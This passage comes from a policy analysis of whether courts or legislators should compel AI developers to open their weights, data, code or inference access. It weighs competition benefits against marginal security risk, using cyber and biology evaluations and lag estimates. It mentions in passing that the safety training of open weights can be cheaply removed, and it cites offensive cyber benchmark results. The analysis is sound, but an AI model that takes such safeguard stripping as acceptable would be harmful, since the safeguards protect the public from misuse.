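Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called for tighter export controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation and compulsory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. AI Central observed that the first two measures would protect Anthropic's own investment. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as united against open-model advocates. It also reported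 that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, had argued that safety scrutiny of open weights could entrench the largest companies. But OpenAI signed within days, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) lists it among the later signatories.

Both camps therefore have money at stake, so their arguments need independent evidence. The letter shows that a large part of the industry wants open models to remain available, but it is not evidence that the same companies would accept a mandate.

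### A safe harbour in exchange for scheduled releases

In October 2026, Gupta, Fuller and Speer proposed giving AI developers protection from antitrust liability in exchange for releasing open-weight models. The leading American developers want this protection, a statutory safe harbour, so that they can cooperate against security threats and the theft or distillation of their models. A developer that claimed it would have to publish "capable open-weight versions" of its models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. A developer could decline both the protection and the duty, so the proposal is weaker than an order to publish.

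Developers do want protection from antitrust liability. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies' lawyers are unsure how it applies to security work. According to Just Security, in-house counsel often will not let researchers contact their counterparts at other developers directly. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a statute for joint research, offers only partial protection.

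How much the public gives up depends on which kinds of cooperation the safe harbour covers. Sharing the details of a break-in hardly affects competition. Amodei asked for far more on 12 September 2026, according to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. He sought a waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. An agreement to improve products more slowly is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent, whatever its merits for safety. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that even common safety tests carry a risk, because a company that helps to set the threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it. The memo proposes a safe harbour for cooperation on safety, theft and distillation. A statute would have to specify whether "safety" includes limits on the pace of development, since open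 weights would be poor compensation for an agreement that slowed all the leading developers.

To count as "capable", the releases must compete with Chinese open-weight models, which had become the default for developers who want a model they can download and modify. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. The authors attribute the popularity of Chinese models largely to price. When weights are public, any company with servers can offer the model, and competition among these hosts drives the price towards the cost of computing.

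A release must also be safe enough to publish and must not threaten the developer's intellectual property. Developers hold back even their old models partly because they fear distillation, since a rival with the weights could generate unlimited training data undetected. The authors believe that some models satisfy all three conditions but concede that there may be few.

Their own figures suggest how narrow the window for release is. They cite the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, which found that the best Chinese open-weight models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, whereas the gap was six to ten months in 2025. If the gap is five months, an American frontier developer that published each model a year after launch would be seven months behind the free Chinese alternative, and would have to publish within five months to beat it. An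 evaluator worried about cyberattacks might want to hold the model back for longer than that, so that defenders could use it first to find and repair flaws. A developer could avoid this conflict by publishing a model that is strong at ordinary office work and weaker at hacking, but the skills needed to write software and to break it overlap a good deal.

The developer's need to recover its training costs further limits when a release could be required. In an invented example, a model costs $700 million to train, and the developer sells a million tokens for $10, of which computing takes $3. At 200 trillion tokens a year, the margin of $7 per million brings in $1.4 billion a year and repays the training cost in six months. If the developer has to publish after four months, hosts can start selling the same model for little more than $3 per million tokens while a third of the training cost is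 still unpaid. The developer could respond by raising its early price or training a cheaper model. A company with more sales would recover its costs faster, but for any developer, a release early enough to beat the Chinese models is also the most expensive kind.

The evaluations are to be independent, so the developer's own safety team cannot be the judge. In the United States, the obvious public candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tested DeepSeek's models in 2025. A private evaluator could also do the work if a statute set its qualifications and stopped the developer from choosing it.

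The choice matters more here than in ordinary safety testing because a developer may want its model to fail. Usually a developer wants its model to pass so that it can start selling. Under the trade, a developer that would rather keep its weights benefits from failing, since it can go on selling the model through its API without publishing the weights. It could submit a model with a dangerous skill it had made no effort to remove, fail, and keep its antitrust protection. A statute could prevent this by requiring the developer to submit a safer version within a fixed time or lose the protection. Someone would also have to check that the model was good enough, since developers might otherwise publish one that was safe but useless. The check would preferably compare it with the best Chinese open-weight model of the same month on tests the developer had not seen.

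The trade may also appeal most to companies that would have to change little. OpenAI already publishes some open-weight models, the gpt-oss series, and might satisfy much of the duty by continuing to do so. Anthropic earns its revenue from closed models and has the largest share of API spending, so it would lose the most by accepting. If it valued the safe harbour at less than the lost sales, it would stay out, and the market leader's models would remain closed.

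### The gap where compulsion would be

None of the officials, companies or think-tank authors above proposed to compel a developer to publish or license its weights unconditionally. Ramzanali and Rajan's neutrality duty would leave the weights with the developer. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, came closest in one sentence of a submission to the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The group suggested that "foundation models and APIs could also be opened" so that developers had reliable access. That wording is compatible with a legal duty but does not call for one.

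A court that compelled a developer to license its model weights could limit the licence to named companies, set a fee and forbid the licensees to pass the weights on. A compelled release would put the weights on a public website for everyone, including people no court would have approved. A release would help small entrants more, because they could begin without negotiating or paying, and the court would not have to set a price. However, the developer would receive no royalty.

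### Whether open weights strengthen competition

In July 2024, NTIA recommended that the government not restrict open weights at that time. It doubted they would much affect competition in the market for the most advanced models. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research* explains that weights are only one of the things a new competitor needs. Meta expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, while leading universities had hundreds. Those chips were worth about $7 billion, nearly three times what a task force had requested for a national research computing programme over six years. A company that receives an existing model's weights still cannot pay to train the next one. NTIA also warned that many products based on a few open models may look like a competitive market while the same few companies control the computing power and skilled staff.

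It was more hopeful about the applications that people build on models. Start-ups would not have to develop a model or pay a developer for one, could switch suppliers more cheaply, and would not depend on an incumbent that might cut off their API access. Hospitals and schools could keep sensitive data on their own machines.

Two years later, the doubt about advanced models looks partly right. It was too pessimistic about capability, since open-weight developers are now only months behind the frontier. Published weights have also helped companies start making models. The Manhattan Institute's memo reports that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 started from Chinese models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) adds that the split between open and closed models in one online marketplace moves with their relative prices and abilities, which is consistent with customers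 treating them as substitutes. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from 1.2% of tokens in late 2024 to peaks of nearly 30% in 2025.

Revenue has shifted much less, with open-weight models still accounting for only 4% of spending in Menlo's figures. Customers who pay less because of competition still benefit from it, but open models have so far put little pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI, the two firms that would most concern a competition authority.

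All this evidence comes from models that developers chose to publish. A mandate would add to an already large supply of open models, so its benefit to competition depends on how much better the model it forces open is than the best one already available. Few customers will switch to a model that is no better, while a much better one would help rivals a lot and may do the same for attackers who previously had only the weaker open models.

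The best evidence on forced sharing comes from the telephone industry. In 1949, the US government sued the Bell System, which ran most American telephone lines and made its own equipment, for excluding other equipment makers. The 1956 settlement left Bell intact but confined it to telecommunications and required it to license its existing patents for free and future ones for a reasonable royalty. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and Schnitzer, 2020) compared how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's patents and similar patents that the settlement did not cover. Citations of Bell's patents rose and stayed higher, largely because of young and small companies, but the paper found no increase in telecommunications equipment.

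Their explanation is that Bell could still shut rivals out of that market. Bell's telephone companies bought equipment from Bell's own factory, Western Electric, so an inventor who used Bell's patents to design a better switch had hardly anyone to sell it to. A maker of hearing aids or computers had plenty of customers, and the decree kept Bell from competing for them.

The same reasoning favours a weights order for uses far from the developer's own business, such as a hospital system or a factory inspection tool. For a rival chatbot or coding tool, the case for an order depends on who controls access to customers. Programmers can install a new coding tool in minutes, so no AI developer controls them as Bell controlled its customers. But a company that owns a phone operating system or a messaging service can favour its own assistant there, which would put a rival at a disadvantage even if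 it had excellent weights. Italy's order about chatbots on WhatsApp dealt with that problem directly, without requiring anyone to share a model. AI developers are also free to enter their licensees' markets, whereas Bell was not.

Bell's patents also kept their value longer. An American patent then lasted 17 years, whereas a model can fall behind within months. A single compelled release would soon lose its effect on competition, and repeated releases would further reduce the reward for training each new model.

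The precedent is least useful for judging the danger of releasing weights. Bell's patents were public, so anyone could already read how the inventions worked, and the decree mainly removed the legal bar to using them. An order to publish weights that a developer has kept secret would give outsiders an ability they did not have.

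## Choosing what must be opened: data, code, weights or inference

The lawyers who drafted the 1956 Bell decree could easily identify what Bell had to license, because every patent has a number and a published description. An AI product such as Claude or Gemini has no such unit. It is a collection of files, programs, records and machines, and a court can order a developer to share some of them without the others. Sharing each one helps a different kind of rival and carries a different danger.

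### The components of an AI system

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), argue that policymakers go wrong when they ask whether a model is open or closed. The three authors, an electrical engineer and two law professors, divide an AI system into eight components:

- computing power, including electricity;
- data;
- source code;
- weights;
- system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer adds to each user's request;
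- operational controls and records, such as filters and logs;
- the application through which people use the model;
- the people who build and train it.

A developer can open each component to a different degree. In one survey of ten leading models, six had public weights, but only one of them, Nvidia's Nemotron-4, also had public training code and some public training data.

The list of components changed between drafts. *Unbundling AI Openness*, the August 2025 draft, had seven and left out the application. An earlier, unfinished draft had six and grouped the weights with other "model artifacts". A legislator should therefore name the particular things a developer must share rather than copy anyone's categories into a statute.

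The OECD's *AI Openness* (2025), a primer for policymakers, uses a shorter list: the code that trains a model, the code that runs it, the weights and the data. It treats computing power and skilled staff as things people need to benefit from openness. It also describes three classes of openness from the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. The lowest class requires the model's architecture, weights and basic documentation. The middle class adds the code for training and testing plus important datasets, and the highest adds the raw training data and a full research paper.

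These classes are a poor guide for a competition order because they measure how completely outsiders can study and reproduce a model. Each class includes everything in the one below, and the lowest already includes the weights, so a court could not use them to make a developer share data but keep its weights. Weights are also the hardest component to take back. Nobel and colleagues' separate choices suit a court better, and they include computing power, which rivals most often lack.

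### What each artifact gives a rival

**Training data** would mainly help a firm that already trains its own models, because the recipient would still need training code, skilled staff and enough chips for a full training run. Nobel and colleagues observe that models trained on public collections rarely match those trained on curated private data. They cite a report that large AI companies pay $25 million to $50 million or more for data licences. Once a rival had a copy of the data, the developer could not see how the rival used it or get it back.

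The developer may also have no right to share the data. A newspaper that licensed its archive to one company has not licensed it to that company's competitors, and users' conversations contain private information. The danger of misuse is usually modest, because most of the text already exists elsewhere. One exception is the record of what was removed. If the developer excluded documents about dangerous pathogens, an attacker could use a list of them to decide what to read.

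**Training code and recipes** would save a rival many failed experiments. The code is the program that runs the training, and the recipe is the know-how around it, such as the mixture of data, the settings and the exercises the model practises on. The rival would still need chips, sometimes of a particular kind. Google trains Gemini on its own chips, called TPUs, which outsiders mostly rent from Google. A rival that received Gemini's training code might have to rent TPUs or rewrite much of the code. The developer could monitor very little afterwards, because engineers who have learned a method can use it anywhere.

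**Base weights** are a model's weights after pretraining. A base model continues a text well but does not reliably follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. A rival that wants to shape the model's skills and manner itself would prefer these weights, though it would need money and expertise to finish the training.

**Safety-trained weights** are those of the finished model, which follows instructions, uses tools and declines some requests. They are ready to use, but the refusals that make them seem safer than base weights offer little protection once someone else has the file. Nobel and colleagues cite researchers who cheaply removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat. The finished weights also contain skills from later training that base weights largely lack, such as working through a long programming task. An attacker who removes the refusals may therefore end up with a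 more capable tool than one who starts from the base model.

Running either set takes much less computing than training did. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, making a file of 1,000 gigabytes. A server with eight chips that each have 141 gigabytes of memory, like Nvidia's H200, has 1,128 gigabytes in total, just enough to hold the file. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, the server costs $24 an hour. A company with millions of users would need many such servers, but an attacker might need only one. A shortage of chips therefore protects the developer from competitors better than it protects the public from criminals. After delivery, the developer has no control over either set.

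**Fine-tuning through an API** lets a customer adapt a model without holding it. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains an adjusted copy on its own servers and sells access to it. The customer needs good examples but no chips. The developer can inspect the examples, test the copy and delete it if it turns out to be dangerous. The testing is necessary because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the developer runs it. Rivals' examples may reveal what they are building to the company they compete with, so an order would need to keep the developer's product teams away from those files.

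**Plain inference** is ordinary API access, which a duty to offer equal terms would make more dependable. Customers can build products with it without having their own chips. The developer keeps its usual control over requests, so this access adds little danger if the model is already on general sale. Customers could still distill the model, although the developer has some chance of noticing.

**Research access to internals** lets outsiders examine the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, or its unedited reasoning, while the weights stay with the developer. It helps people who want to know why a model fails, but it gives a competitor little to sell. Nobel and colleagues note that OpenAI gives the UK AI Security Institute tightly controlled access to its models. Wider access would carry some risk, because even the confidence scores attached to a model's answers can help an attacker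 find inputs that fool it, and detailed outputs make distillation easier. The developer can limit both risks by keeping the work on its own servers and recording each session.

### Two traps in drafting

An order to share only weights has the problem NTIA described, because rivals get a product without the means to make the next one. Nobel and colleagues list four things a large company can withhold while publishing weights: computing power, the hosting and interface tools that deliver a model to customers, training data and expert staff. A rival could sell the model for some months but would then have to ask the developer for a newer one. By then the developer may have stopped publishing weights, as Meta did with Muse Spark.

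Rivals with plenty of chips can avoid this problem. They can continue training another firm's model, as some American developers have done with Chinese weights. They can also use that model to generate new training text, which partly makes up for missing data. Small firms, which have the weakest bargaining position, can't do either on a large scale.

A court that is afraid of releasing dangerous weights might order the developer to share its training recipe instead. More people would then know how to make a dangerous model, and they would decide which safeguards to include. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a model to a certain level of skill costs $300 million with public methods and $100 million with the secret recipe. If 20 organisations can afford the first sum and 60 can afford the second, the order allows 40 more organisations to train such a model. If computing then becomes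 half as expensive, the cost with the recipe falls to $50 million, which more organisations can afford. A recipe may also stay useful for several generations of models, whereas weights fall behind in months.

The part of a recipe that teaches a single skill can be much cheaper to use than the whole. For example, a developer might train its model to find software flaws by having it attempt thousands of practice break-ins that a program scores. Anyone with those exercises could use them to train a free open-weight model and avoid the cost of pretraining. An order to share recipes should exclude such material, although it would be hard to separate from ordinary programming exercises. Methods for safety training are a better candidate for sharing, because they help rivals build models that refuse dangerous requests.

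Export controls on chips reduce the danger from recipients abroad. Nobel and colleagues point out that a foreign firm without advanced chips can do little with nominally open components. But they cite a report that smugglers moved $1 billion worth of Nvidia's AI chips into China despite the controls.

### Defining "the model"

A coding assistant may use a small model to complete lines, a large one for difficult tasks and a third program to choose between them. It may also have filters that screen requests and answers, a tool that runs code and a long system prompt. Two products with identical weights can behave very differently if these other components differ. In 2025, xAI used the system prompt to tell its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and within days Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler".

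If an order covers only "the model", the developer can deliver the large model's weights and keep everything else that makes its own assistant good. If it covers "the product", it may include tools that belong to other companies, or filters whose design attackers would like to study. Nobel and colleagues give the example of deepfake makers, who can adjust their images until a public detection program no longer catches them. A recipient could instead send text to the developer's filter and receive a verdict without seeing the filter's code. This kind of access matters most when the order is for weights, because the weights file does not include filters that run outside the model.

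A workable definition of what must be opened would start from what customers buy. The order could cover the weights, software and instructions that produce the answers in a named service on a given date. A schedule would list each component and whether the recipient gets a copy, may only send requests to it, or gets no access. An independent tester could run the same tasks on the developer's product and on the delivered package. A large difference in results would suggest that something was missing from the package.

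The order must also specify the licence terms. Llama's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, and a separate policy bans certain uses. If an order mentioned only weights, a developer could deliver them under a licence that its main competitors could not accept. In Europe, loose definitions already let developers benefit from minimal releases. According to Nobel and colleagues, the EU's AI Act favours certain models with open weights without requiring developers to disclose their training data or fine-tuning methods.

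### Whether successors are included

An order that names one version of a model soon loses its value because developers replace their models often. A developer could also avoid the order by slightly changing the model and renaming it. To prevent this, the order could cover any model that the developer trains from the named one, distils from it or offers to the same customers as its replacement.

It makes sense for an order opening inference to cover successor models automatically, since the developer can still filter or suspend a new model that proves dangerous. Automatic coverage is much riskier for weights, because a judge who ordered the release of all successors for five years would be deciding about models whose abilities nobody yet knows. It would be safer to extend the order to each new set of weights only after assessing its risks. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on advanced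 open-weight models, recommends that rigorous risk assessment determine how openly a developer releases a model. It found no commonly adopted standard for making that decision, so the court or legislature would have to write the test.

Some customers also need continued access to older versions of a model. A hospital that has spent months checking a model's letters for errors doesn't want that model to change overnight. An order for inference should therefore require the developer to keep each version available for a fixed period, perhaps a year, unless a security problem forces it to stop.

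### Three recipients, three artifacts

Suppose a coding start-up, a hospital and a rival laboratory all ask a court for access to the same developer's technology.

The start-up sells a programming tool and needs the newest model as fast as the developer's own tool gets it, so inference access is enough. Getting the weights would suit it worse, because it would have to rent servers and would be left with an ageing model.

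The hospital wants to draft discharge letters without sending patient records to another company, so it needs weights it can run on its own machines. A modest model with no special skill in hacking or biology would be enough. The hospital may not need the court for this. Nobel and colleagues cite a study of complex cases from a Boston teaching hospital, in which the open-weight model Llama 3.1 suggested possible diagnoses about as well as leading closed models did.

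The laboratory wants to train a competing model. Access to inference will not be enough, and the developer's terms may forbid training on the answers. Weights would give the laboratory a head start, but they are the most dangerous thing it could request. Training data with the hazardous material removed would be safer, but the laboratory would need enough computing power to use it. Computing power may be the main obstacle, since a new grid connection takes five to seven years in some regions.

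| | Coding start-up | Hospital | Rival laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least dangerous artifact that suffices | Inference, including new versions | Safety-trained weights of a modest model | Filtered training data, if it has the chips |
| What else it needs | Its own software and customers | A server and staff to run it | Very large computing power, training code, researchers |
| What the developer can monitor or withdraw | Every request; the whole service | Nothing after delivery, except through the licence | Nothing after delivery, except through the licence |
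| Main danger | Distillation; misuse by the tool's users | Theft or alteration of the weights, limited by the model's modest abilities | Leaks of private or copyrighted data; a strong new model with unknown safeguards |

All three applicants have a reason to ask for more than they need, so the court could make each explain why a less dangerous form of access would not meet its needs. The hospital would have to show why it can't use fine-tuning through an API, perhaps because privacy law requires its records to stay on site. A start-up that asked for weights would have to show what it cannot build with inference access alone, and it would probably fail.

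## Estimating the added danger of a mandated release

If a rival persuades a court that only a model's weights would be enough, the court still has to estimate the marginal risk of releasing them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes a six-step method for doing so, adapted from computer security. Most of its 25 authors were academics, but a few worked for companies with a stake in open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

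### The marginal-risk method, step by step

One of the paper's worked examples is the automated search for software flaws. A court could also use this example when deciding whether to order the release of a model that can do such searches.

The court would begin by identifying who might misuse the model, with what resources, and how. A foreign intelligence service may already have a comparable model, so a release would add little to its abilities, while a small extortion gang would gain more. Kapoor and colleagues complain that people often lump cyber threats together, although finding a software flaw and writing malware need separate analyses.

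The next step is to describe the existing risk, meaning what the gang could do without the model. It could use fuzzers, which feed software random inputs until something breaks, or Metasploit, a free kit for testing a network's defences by attacking it. It also has an advantage over defenders, who have to deal with every flaw when an attacker needs only one.

The added danger also depends on existing defences. Companies layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything, and many pay outsiders who report flaws. If those defences would stop an attack even if a model had helped plan it, the release adds little danger.

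The fourth step is to assess the evidence of added risk. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had used an open model to automate the search for software flaws. They also warned against assuming that a closed model is safe, since its developer cannot easily tell a criminal's request from an engineer's. A court therefore needs to compare the released model with the open models people can already download and with the same model behind its API. To use invented numbers, if the developer's filters stop 90% of malicious requests, releasing the weights would let attackers make ten times as many successful requests, but only twice as many if the filters stop half.

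The court would then ask how easily people could defend themselves against the new risk. Kapoor and colleagues were fairly optimistic about software flaws, because defenders can run the same models on their own code and have better access to it than attackers do. They were pessimistic about their other example, sexual images made without the subject's consent, because open image models run on an ordinary laptop and can be adapted to depict a particular person, and plausible defences are weak. They judged the marginal risk low for software flaws and considerable for the images, so a single verdict on open models would have been wrong about one of them.

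Finally, the court should state its uncertainties and assumptions. The reassuring conclusion about software flaws, for example, was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools and would use them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They judged these six insufficient on their own to establish an added risk, but did not call them wrong. A study that skips the comparison with existing tools also cannot establish that a release is safe. The method leaves out any danger that nobody has thought of yet. It also leaves out the benefits of a release, so a court would have to weigh the gain to competition separately.

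### The official finding of 2024 and what has changed

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) used a similar test. To count as marginal, a risk had to be:

1. greater with public weights than with closed ones;
2. greater than the risk from other technologies and from smaller AI models;
3. greater than the risk from weights already in circulation.

In July 2024, NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It wrote that no model of the time helped with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons beyond what people could find on the internet, and that the added cyber risk was unclear. It also noted that nearly all the research concerned models already released, so evidence for restricting a dangerous model might come only after its release.

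NTIA was considering whether to stop developers who wanted to publish their models, not whether to force unwilling developers to do so. Its finding that the evidence was too weak to support a ban is therefore not evidence for a mandate, and it doesn't prove that a forced release would be harmless.

The evidence on model capabilities has also changed since NTIA's 2024 report. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on tasks graded by the experience a human would need. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that in 2023 models could complete tasks for people with under a year's experience, and that in 2025 they could complete some that typically require ten years or more. It also found that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. These are test results and do not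 show that models have been used in attacks.

Open models have gained practical hacking skills as well. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. This is easier than discovering an unknown flaw, because a public fix points towards the flaw it repairs, but users could not yet install the fixes. The optimistic assumption about defenders' access also failed at least once, when closed models' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's staff during the break-in of July 2026.

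Developers have reached similar conclusions about their own best models. Several publish capability levels at which they promise stronger safeguards. In December 2025, OpenAI warned that coming models might reach "High", the second-highest level in its framework for cyber risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported that success in practice hacking contests had risen from 27% for an August 2025 model to 76% for a November one. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, according to the model's system card. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, the company placed Astra at "Critical". Its 2025 framework uses that level for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

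A capability threshold describes what a model can do, which may differ from what its release would add. If open models already had the same ability, releasing a model above the threshold might change little. If the model is well ahead of every open one, its release would add nearly all of the ability the threshold describes. The developer decides whether its own model crosses the threshold, and a developer that wants to keep its weights private benefits from a finding of danger, so an independent tester should repeat the evaluation.

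### Why the most useful releases tend to be the riskiest

A compelled release helps rivals most when the model is well ahead of those already freely available, and the same lead helps attackers. An authority that selects models by their value to competitors will therefore tend to select those whose release would add the most risk.

This argument assumes that commercial and hazardous skills go together, but they need not. Businesses pay for models that summarise contracts, answer customers and write routine software, none of which requires skill at hacking. Many companies already find open models good enough for such work. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports that Revolut, a British online bank, moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and Codex to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90%. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models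 Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue.

These examples weaken the case for a mandate as much as the case against it, because a company satisfied with a free model does not need a court to order the release of a better one. The difficult cases concern work for which the free models still fall short. There, the closed models' lead in commercially useful capabilities does seem to coincide with a lead in hazardous ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that open model, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, with three closed American ones. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

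| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on known flaws in Chrome's script engine | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Rewriting programs in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| School mathematics competition | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

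The closed models barely lead on the science and mathematics tests, but they have a large lead on the long programming task, where the four models rank in the same order as on the hacking test. Four models are far too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because both tasks require a model to understand a large program and work on it for a long time without losing track. An order to release the best coding model would probably release one of the best hacking models too. A model that leads in translation, speech recognition or reading medical scans would be a better candidate for mandated release, since its lead may not extend to any dangerous capability.

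Defenders also gain from stronger models, and in principle their gain could outweigh the attackers'. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces a post about a paper that measured one such gain. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to 13 large American companies from April 2026, and they then disclosed about 120% more software flaws than expected from a comparison group of 267 Chinese technology companies. Compared with 26 large non-Chinese companies, the gain was only about 40%. Anthropic had chosen the 13 companies, and they might have improved faster than others even without the model. They also got the model without a public release, so the result supports giving defenders access but is weak evidence about the effects of giving everyone access.

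Public release reaches small defenders that a selective programme misses. They may need access most, but they are often slow to act. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, who argues that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who directs the safety group SaferAI, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right about different defenders. A browser maker with its own security team can fix a flaw within days, while a hospital may run old equipment that must be taken out of service to update.

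The remaining objection is that open models will soon catch up anyway, so a mandate would only make the danger arrive sooner. The strength of this objection depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The four-to-seven-month figure in the Manhattan Institute's memo comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a weak cipher. Of these, 18 suited people with little security experience and eight required an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as the best closed models of February, four months earlier.

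The other kind of test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse than a mid-range closed model released seven months before it. The simulated networks had no defenders, so the results don't measure how well any of these models would do against an alert security team. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

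Other estimates fall in a similar range, though they measure different things. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open models had since January trailed by an average of four months on its general index. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study in which Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used 291 hacking tasks and ten professional testers. The table lists the estimates by date. The CAISI lags are approximate and based on the release dates of the closed models that CAISI found comparable to GLM-5.2.

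| Estimate | Skill | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests in 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 |
| Lyptus Research, spring 2026 | Cyber | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 |

All these figures are backward-looking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) explains the method for a similar measure, which is to take a new open model, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high and count the months between them. A court needs a forward-looking estimate of how long an open model will take to match the closed one it might order released. The two periods are equal if both groups improve steadily, but they differ after a sudden jump. Epoch AI's four-month lag, for example, corresponded to eight points on its index, about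 the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Such a jump occurred in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 improved on earlier models' hacking ability by more than almost any previous release AISI had seen. AISI warned that its lag figures could not predict when open models would match these two. According to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within six to 12 months. In the same article, Drew Dennison, chief technology officer of the security company Semgrep, said in July that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at turning a suspected flaw into a working attack, although GLM-5.2 had just beaten several closed Claude models in Semgrep's test of finding one common kind of flaw.

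Tests of Kimi K3 confirmed that difference later the same month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model on the flaws in Chrome's script engine. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, TechInformed reported, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, but the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The closed models had an advantage, because UK AISI and CAISI had switched off safeguards that the public versions keep.

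The gap looked much smaller in November. Mediafax reports a test by the evaluation company Vals AI in which a restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of its objectives in simulated company networks, and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%. In the harder network, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. A court should therefore use the lag for the particular threat it identified at the start, because an average over all hacking skills could hide a long lead in the relevant one.

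Price also matters, because an attacker can run a cheap model many times. AISI estimated that a long run in its simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Claude run. If the cheaper model succeeds in only 2% of runs, the chance that at least one of 70 succeeds is 1 − 0.98^70, or about 76%. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time.

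### Biology

AISI's lag figures cover only cyber tasks, and the institute warns against extending them to other skills. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models did. That test did not check whether the answers were right, so it does not show how far open models trail in biology.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial with 153 participants, is the best experiment on whether models help beginners in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models available in mid-2025 and the other only the internet, and both attempted a series of laboratory tasks relevant to virus work. The main measure was whether a participant completed the core series. Completion rates were 5.2% in the AI group and 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

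Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It cannot rule out that the models doubled beginners' chance of success on a typical task, and it did not test trained scientists or later models. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

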